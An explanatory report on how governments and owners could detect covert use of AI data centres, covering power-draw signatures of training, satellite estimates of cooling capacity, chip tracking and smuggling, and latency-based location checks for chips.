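# Detecting covert use of, and interference with, AI data centres and their network links

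## How AI data centres work and what there is to check

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can usually tell that they exist. But even after a site is built, it is often unclear who is using its computing power, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. Governments that want to limit AI development have reason to find out, and so do owners who suspect that someone else is using their machines. The available methods rely on electricity use, heat, network traffic and the records that chips keep.

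### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip that performs the arithmetic of neural networks many operations at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. A server combines several accelerators with ordinary processors, which load data, start jobs and save results. Servers are stacked in racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times Epoch AI's figure for a rack in a data centre without AI. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, needs 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such loads affect power systems.

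A cluster is a set of accelerators with links fast enough for them to share one job. These links form the back-end (or "east-west") network, while the front-end (or "north-south") network connects the cluster to the outside world. Training needs a very fast back end because the accelerators must repeatedly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. A user's question and the model's answer are only a small amount of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to limit training. A group of, say, 128 accelerators would keep its fast internal links, but its external connection would be capped at a speed that is sufficient for text and too slow for gradients. The group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

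Electricity from the grid passes through site distribution, an uninterruptible supply with batteries, a power supply in the rack, and regulators beside the accelerator before it reaches the chip. Each stage loses some energy, and a meter could be installed at any of them. A meter at the building's entrance records far more than the accelerators' power use. Epoch AI estimates that adding the rest of the server multiplies GPU power by 1.53, adding switches and other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and adding cooling and electrical losses multiplies it again by 1.4. The total is 2.44 times GPU power, so at full load the GPUs account for only about 41% of the reading at the entrance.

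Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. In a modern AI data centre, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or evaporative cooling towers then release the heat into the outside air. This equipment has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

To compare sites with different chips, researchers count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rule of thumb of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. The rule works well enough for present sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database, holds about 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of power for computing equipment, or 0.85 kilowatts each before cooling. But each generation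 of chip needs less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Nebraska site, lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW today and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW. A search that reliably finds every site above a fixed number of megawatts will therefore miss more computing capacity each year.

### How training and inference load the equipment

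In large-scale training, thousands of accelerators each process a share of the data and calculate gradients from it. They then exchange and combine their gradients, update the weights and begin again. Engineers call this synchronous training because no accelerator can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. Power draw is high while the chips calculate and lower while they exchange data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model the cycle as repeating about once a second, with calculation taking up 55 to 80% of it and power dropping by roughly 30% during the exchange.

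Others report much deeper swings. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on equipment that protects the grid from them, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second. Part of the difference probably comes from software, since an accelerator that keeps calculating while it sends data does not fall idle. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) attributes the swings to communication that does not overlap with calculation. It also describes a program that draws extra power during the dips, which removed the training pulses from a large cluster's load. The program was meant to protect the electricity supply, so a smooth load does not prove that an operator is hiding something.

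The inference workload depends on when users send requests. Each request begins with a short burst of intense calculation while the model processes the prompt, followed by a longer, less demanding phase while it generates the answer piece by piece. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the workload has no fixed period. Over longer spans, Mughees and colleagues describe daily and weekly patterns that track demand. A training run, by contrast, holds thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days or months. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, for instance, on 16,000 H100s.

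The contrast does not always hold. Running a finished model over a large file of questions, with no users waiting, means repeating the same synchronised steps, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that such a job may look like training in power measurements. A steady rhythm in the load shows that the work is periodic, but identifying the work requires further evidence.

### Who is hiding what from whom

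Three different conflicts come under the heading of covert use and interference, and they give the person doing the checking very different advantages.

The operator, who runs the data centre and controls its hardware and software, may hide work from a verifier. The verifier is an outside party, such as a treaty inspectorate, that does not take the operator's word. The operator can falsify almost anything the machines report about themselves, for example by omitting a job from a log or altering software to understate how busy a chip has been. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls everything behind the meter, but not the meter itself, and knows the detector and its alarm threshold. When the parties are states, each may suspect the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would require each state to prove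 its own compliance while it checks the other's.

An intruder or insider may use a cluster without the owner's permission, for example by running private jobs with a stolen password. In this case the owner does the checking, and has the advantage of knowing which jobs should be running and being able to read the chips' telemetry (their reports of utilisation, temperature and power). It is still difficult to pick out one improper job among many proper ones. An intruder who gains administrator rights removes much of the owner's advantage, because they can then falsify the same readings that a dishonest operator could.

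An attacker may disrupt the computation or its links by corrupting results, slowing a training run or cutting a cable. The damage is often obvious, but the attacker conceals the cause. Ordinary faults make this easier because they can have similar effects. Kimpson and colleagues report, from studies of working clusters, that overheating chips and congested links can cut a cluster's throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours without any interference.

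A method that works well for an owner can be useless to a treaty inspector, and the kind of conclusion sought also differs. Detection means concluding from a measurement that an event has happened. Attribution means establishing who caused it. Verification is broader than either. Harack and colleagues define it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Verification usually has to support the claim that no violation took place, and the absence of an alarm is evidence for that claim only if a violation would probably have triggered one.

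Detecting a violation does not always show who is responsible. If a forbidden training run is found on rented chips, the customer, the cloud company or the host government may be responsible. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a duty to report, so that a cloud company or government that stays silent about a violation on its own premises or territory comes under suspicion. This suspicion is justified only if the silent party could have noticed the violation, which is less likely if the customer disguised the work well.

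### The questions an agreement poses

Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, a verifier of an agreement to limit AI work has to find out three things: whether the declared work ran as stated, whether anything else ran on the known chips, and whether there are unknown chips. These checks address three ways of cheating. An operator might declare one model and train another, truthfully declare every job except one that it runs in spare hours, or keep a cluster at an undeclared site. If a verifier can rule out all three, no large violation is possible, where "large" means using thousands of high-end chips for several months. The framework also covers whether accurately declared work obeys the rules, for instance whether a model passes the required safety tests, but checking that involves evaluating models rather than monitoring hardware.

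A cheater needs only one gap, so the whole arrangement is only as strong as its weakest check. Small violations of several kinds could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin in the thresholds and want up to six largely independent layers of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem in much the same way and expect the search for unknown chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

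A limit on "large" training runs can't be enforced until "large" is defined by a number. Most proposals set a threshold for the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation, that a training run may use. A separate unit, FLOP per second, measures how fast a cluster can work. In four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the total above which training is forbidden ranges from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest to 10^27 in the two most permissive. The strictest draft also requires monitoring of training runs from 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Total FLOP is an imperfect proxy for danger. As training methods improve, the same abilities need less computation, so a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering them.

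An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a month to reach 10^25 and eight years to reach 10^27. The same cluster provides 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the operator's declared jobs account for nine-tenths of those hours, the remaining tenth is enough for about 10^24 FLOP, which is an entire forbidden run under the strictest draft and a thousandth of one under the most permissive.

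Scher and Thiergart write that the verifier aims to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This requires estimating how much computation took place, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats as a separate problem from recognising what type of work it was. A meter might be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

Yonadav Shavit opened this line of work with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit asked how governments could enforce rules on large training runs, at home or between rival states, without seeing each other's models and data. Under the proposal, accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, operators would keep enough records to show by partial re-running how those weights arose, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an unrecorded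 stock. Shavit assumed a "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Against such a party, inspectors can check a sample of chips. If 1% of the chips in a country hold traces of a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Larger runs leave traces on more chips, so detecting them takes fewer inspections. The scheme concentrated on training and relied on functions inside chips that the operator possesses. Later researchers have extended the idea to inference and looked for sensors that the operator does not control.

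### Detection rates and false alarms

Every method in this field misses some violations and flags some innocent cases. Its detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Making a method more sensitive raises both rates. The detection rate also depends on what the operator does to avoid detection, so a rate measured on operators who make no effort to hide is a poor guide to how well the method would catch one who has studied it.

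Even a small false-alarm rate can be unworkable when a detector makes many decisions. Kimpson and colleagues divide a facility's power readings into five-minute windows and set their alarm so that 1% of innocent windows trigger it. A day has 288 windows, so one honest facility produces an average of 288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day. If the errors are independent, only about one day in 18 will pass without an alarm. A hundred honest facilities would produce 288 alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

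The remedy is to judge the day as a whole. A site where training sets off the alarm in 96% of windows collects about 276 alarms in a day, which is easy to tell apart from a site with three. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows with a statistical test designed to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over an entire run of observations, and it wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days. The test's weak point is that it assumes the windows are independent. Equipment with its own regular cycle could trigger the detector in window after window, and combining the windows would then make the verifier more confident in a false alarm. Because the facilities were simulated, a verifier would have to measure the false-alarm rate again on real ones known to be honest. Even if the rate of 3 in 2,000 held, a hundred honest sites that each faced a new test every day would together produce a false alarm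 about once a week.

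## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Analysts can photograph its cooling equipment from space, estimate how much heat that equipment can remove, and use that figure to estimate how much electricity the site uses and how many chips it holds. This can in principle work for an undeclared site, but analysts need to know roughly where to look, and the site has to be large enough to stand out from the factories, hospitals and warehouses around it.

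### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers compile a public database of nearly a hundred AI data centres. They usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement or a local news story, before turning to satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings of the same design as an Amazon site in Indiana.

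Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators along its side; and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. The researchers rely most on the cooling. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that outsiders often have little information about a site's power, and that cooling is a useful clue to it.

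To make an estimate, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure or count their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas complete the chain:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

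IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, and the cooling overhead allows for this. The server and IT overheads cover the rest of the server and the switches, and together come to a factor of about 1.74. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

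Epoch AI checked the first step at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI has such a direct check for only two sites, and the model was very accurate on both. Where the researchers could compare the model with another estimate, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. They expect 80% of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. The product specifications alone would allow an error of a factor of two in either direction.

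Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove far more heat for the same fan area. Its resulting estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### A worked example

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight data centre buildings with rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. About 103 MW of that is IT power, which matches a figure from the developer, Crusoe. Each building holds roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips, so each chip uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the server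 and switches. Each chip has the computing capacity of about 2.5 H100s, which gives 127,000 H100-equivalents per building. For all eight buildings, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents.

If the cooling equipment were the only evidence, the factor of 1.4 would leave a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. The narrower estimate depends on statements from companies that want to publicise the site, and an undeclared site would have none.

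Even at Abilene, the images don't reliably show when a building starts operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but in late April Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was in operation. That is enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI dates the last two buildings to 1 November by assuming that they took as long to finish as an earlier one. Those two buildings account for a quarter of the site's estimated computing capacity.

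An estimate of a site's computing capacity can be wrong even when the power estimate behind it is sound. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate only moved from 199 to 197 MW. According to its log of changes, *AI data centers updates*, it had first assumed a single type of Huawei chip, then a mixture of four types, including a weaker Nvidia one. The site would look the same from above with either set of chips. If the owner discloses nothing, an inspector might know a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 but its computing capacity only to within a factor of two or more.

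Other equipment on the site can at least help confirm the power estimate. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the cooling for four buildings implies a capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's work. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. Such agreement makes a large error unlikely, but generators are becoming a less reliable check because the largest new sites often install less backup than they need at full load.

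### What resolution limits and what heat adds

The resolution of a satellite image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten metres, which is enough to see land being cleared and roofs being built. Identifying substations, generators and cooling towers requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and Epoch AI wants 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a chiller. A recent image of that quality costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. An analyst can therefore watch a whole region for new construction at almost no cost, but has to pay for a sharper image of each candidate site, and persistent cloud can delay that image.

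Better resolution doesn't help if the equipment is indoors, as water-cooled chillers usually are. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, though the researchers expect the design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

Ordinary images also show a site's power capacity rather than its actual consumption, which Epoch AI puts at 60 to 80% of capacity on average. To judge whether a building is running at all, the researchers look for indirect signs. One reason they concluded that buildings at Horinger were operating was the coloured smears on the cooling towers' fans. These appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions water vapour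 above the towers and cars parked outside.

Thermal infrared sensors measure heat more directly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started up and what type of cooling it has. Thermal imaging from orbit is less developed, and the Federation of American Scientists treats it as a subject for future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so one of the fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide in its images. The sensor might show that a row of towers was warm, or that a roof without visible fans was hotter than its neighbours, but it could not replace the fan count. It would mainly provide evidence that a site is in use.

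### Where images contradicted announcements

Satellite images have been most useful for checking claims about sites that analysts already know about. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the Federation of American Scientists accepts that claim. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework only appears close to completion in late August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

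The second case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. Counting its chillers and cooling towers gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW, and its substations helped narrow this range. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW, and analysts inferred the same for another of similar size. The utility's later figures confirmed that inference.

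Outsiders also caught a breach of the rules at Colossus. Permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines, but in spring 2025 campaigners sent an aeroplane over the site to check, and its photographs showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite image could have revealed the breach too, which is plausible because analysts later counted the turbines from orbit. But the campaigners already had a reason to look at this site and a permit to compare with the photographs, and someone searching for undeclared sites would start without either.

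### How the signal fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine the visible signs of data centres, from large sites down to small ones, allowing about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. They use a government survey of commercial property to compare each size with ordinary buildings in the United States.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
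|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

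A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, so a tall array of them would look unusual beside such a small building. The chillers at a site a tenth of that size could belong to a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket, and a site a hundredth of that size has no distinctive exterior features.

The survey figures support the last step better than the first. Cooling towers occur on 3% of smaller buildings and central chillers on 3% of all buildings. Neither is common, but 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000 candidates. The 10 MW site is unusual for the size of its towers relative to the building, which the survey does not measure.

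The sizes in the table also depend on the chips. At Horinger, where Huawei's chips need more than twice as much power as Abilene's for the same work, 10 MW of IT power supports fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A country that has to rely on less efficient chips would therefore find it harder to hide the same amount of computing.

Small sites matter if an agreement sets a low threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the strictest draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. That draft also requires monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s, a rule that could not be enforced with satellite imagery.

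### Recognising a site and finding one

The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four sites below 10 MW (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the result does not show where in that range recognition begins to fail.

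Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites the sample contained, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were ten sites above 10 MW, a classifier that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. If there were a hundred, finding them all would make a miss rate above 3% unlikely. They also give no false-alarm rate, and in a search of a million buildings even a rate of 0.1% would produce a thousand false leads.

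Finding a data centre by searching a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick out even very large sites without already knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated searching as mostly conceptual so far. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. These judgements put the smallest site that an open search can find in practice well above the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten take from the classifier.

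The growth of Epoch AI's database suggests that effort explains some of the difference. The database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and 46% by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79% for the later figure. The researchers leave out most sites that opened before 2024 and concentrate on the largest, so these percentages aren't detection rates, and the missing share may include publicly known sites.

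### Electricity records

Electricity records may help identify a data centre in a building that looks ordinary. Utilities have records of how much power each customer uses, and most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching these records for loads that are high and nearly constant around the clock.

Many other customers fit this description. At 10 MW, they include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, some as large as 500 MW. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325, but it probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. At 1 MW, the possible matches also include cold stores, supermarkets and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, the United States alone has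 millions of customers of about the right size. The search may also miss some AI sites, because power use at a data centre that mainly answers users' questions rises and falls over the day.

The records are most useful in combination with images. A plain building with a load of 10 MW is worth visiting, and so is a building with large cooling towers and no obvious industrial purpose. If each source missed 30% of sites and their misses were independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the two together would miss only 9%. Independence is doubtful when an operator is trying to hide, because the operator would try to disguise both the building and its power supply.

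The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a project could withhold. An operator who generates power on site leaves no utility record. At large sites the generating equipment is visible, as the turbines at Colossus were, but it may not remain suspicious, because some US policies now encourage data centres to supply their own power.

### Deliberate concealment

Everything so far assumes that the operator makes no special effort to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the operator does make such an effort, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the upper end would be difficult. Sites of this size would cost roughly $380 million to $3.8 billion before any spending on secrecy, based on Epoch AI's rule of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Many governments and some companies could afford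 that.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but a state can refuse them its airspace. Ground sensors are one of the few ways to examine an underground site, because they can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans. They have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search, and damping can weaken the signal. Koopmanschap and Barten expect informants to make up for some of these limits, and note that the largest hidden cluster can be only about as big as the stock of chips with no known owner.

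Their conclusion rests on limited evidence, since the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from Clymer's analysis alone and they describe active concealment as under-investigated. Intelligence agencies may have better sensors and sources than open research reveals, in which case smaller sites could be detectable. Larger sites might also go undetected, because the classifier was not tested on buildings designed to deceive it. The range is best read as what public evidence cannot exclude, and is a poor guide to what a well-funded agency would miss.

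Estimates from 2026 of how a secret national project would fare come mainly from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in data centres too large to hide and the rest through sales records. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. A post on further research, *Plan A*, calls the modelling of covert projects a current best guess.

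These percentages are the share of chips that a search would find, not the probability of finding a secret project. A government hiding a cluster would try to keep its chips among the missing 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the missing share would be about 300,000 chips. If these were all H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of peak speed, they would take a little over three months to reach 10^27 operations, the limit in the most permissive draft agreements.

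## Accounting for chips and checking where they are

Inspectors can also track chips instead of searching for buildings. If they know how many accelerators exist and can account for nearly all of them, they know how large a hidden cluster could be, even if they never find one. This requires a record of who received each chip and a way to confirm that the chip is still at its recorded location.

### Chips or buildings

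Scher and Thiergart argue that an international verifier should concentrate on tracking chips because hidden sites may be too small to find. An operator could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the size reliably recognised in public satellite searches. More efficient chips would cut that to about 2.3 MW after two years, at the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite. A government intent on cheating could still afford the split if it raised the cost of the run by 30%.

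Chips are also closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. A rule opening every site above 5 MW to inspection would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, most without accelerators and some running classified government networks. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

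The main weakness of this argument is that a record of new chips does not cover chips sold before the record began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors who control all new production still need to search for hidden sites, but only when an agreement starts. A record can also be false. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Inspectors who check only declared chips could likewise miss undeclared ones.

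Scher and Thiergart favour both counting chips and monitoring data centres, though they think monitoring alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where cheating is less sophisticated. Between rival states, the chip count limits how much computing capacity could be hidden, and finding a hidden data centre would be evidence that the count is wrong.

### A ledger from factory to rack

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors record each new accelerator at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging (which joins the processor to its memory) and installation in a monitored facility. A few companies control the necessary stages. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print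 the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare the counts from different stages. A packaging plant that received memory for more accelerators than it reported would have to explain the difference.

Even records kept at the factory need to show who the real customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. An accurate production count would have included all of these chips, but under the front companies' names.

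Chips become harder to track after they are sold. Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to their users and others through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records. They rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide their ownership. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of cumulative shipments, but these do not show which chips are in a particular building today.

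Physical inspection is stronger, but a prepared operator can defeat a superficial inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and cryptographically verifying the identity of powered-on chips.

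They also propose random return requests, an idea from Grunewald's earlier work. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner has moved a tenth of its chips abroad, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The disruption would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators found that about 0.45% a year needed replacing. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number.

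### The chips without a known owner

Nobody has such a ledger for the chips already in use, so the best public substitute is an estimate of who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to individual companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

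A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so 4.5 million is a first upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace enough of these to lower the limit to around a million. If all million were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10^27 operations, the limit in the most permissive draft agreements, in 29 days. They would also draw about a gigawatt, so a government would probably have to divide them among many sites. If it used a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, each would be near the smallest size that satellite searches can recognise.

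The AI Futures Project's estimate implies a lower limit, of about 300,000 chips, but it assumes access to company records and inspections, which outside researchers do not have.

Ownership is also easier to establish than location. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover 78% of chips, while its site database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. The ownership figures need regular updating because production continues. If the stock of chips doubled and the figures still covered 78%, about 9 million chips would have no identified owner.

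The limit of a million also holds only if the 15.7 million traced chips are still with their recorded owners. If 2% of them had been secretly moved, another 314,000 would be missing from the calculation. The Super Micro charges describe a case like this, where the paperwork and labels match but the chips are elsewhere.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Public accounts of smuggling usually give the value of the goods, not the number of chips. The Super Micro case involves "billions of dollars' worth" of AI chips, according to a congressional committee's summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025 prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals accused of sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly connected to chips bound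 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. These are charges that a court may reject.

Journalists have found larger flows of chips than any single case shows. A *Financial Times* investigation concluded that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Grunewald told Transformer that consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of over $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

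An H100 costs $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, since smugglers charge a premium and often sell whole servers. Nvidia has called known diversion insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). 25,000 chips is a small share of national capacity, but if an agreement forbade training above 10^25 operations, that many chips could complete a prohibited run in about 12 days.

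### Measuring distance by delay

Inspectors cannot visit every chip, so researchers have looked for a way to check locations remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because data centre walls block satellite signals and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

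A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip. Because the number is new each time, an old reply cannot be reused.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to go both ways. The round-trip time therefore sets a limit:

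Maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km away. That rules out Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and all of China. Measurements from several servers give several circles on the map, and the chip must be in the area where they overlap.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because internet traffic often takes long detours. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 km from the server or in the same building. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

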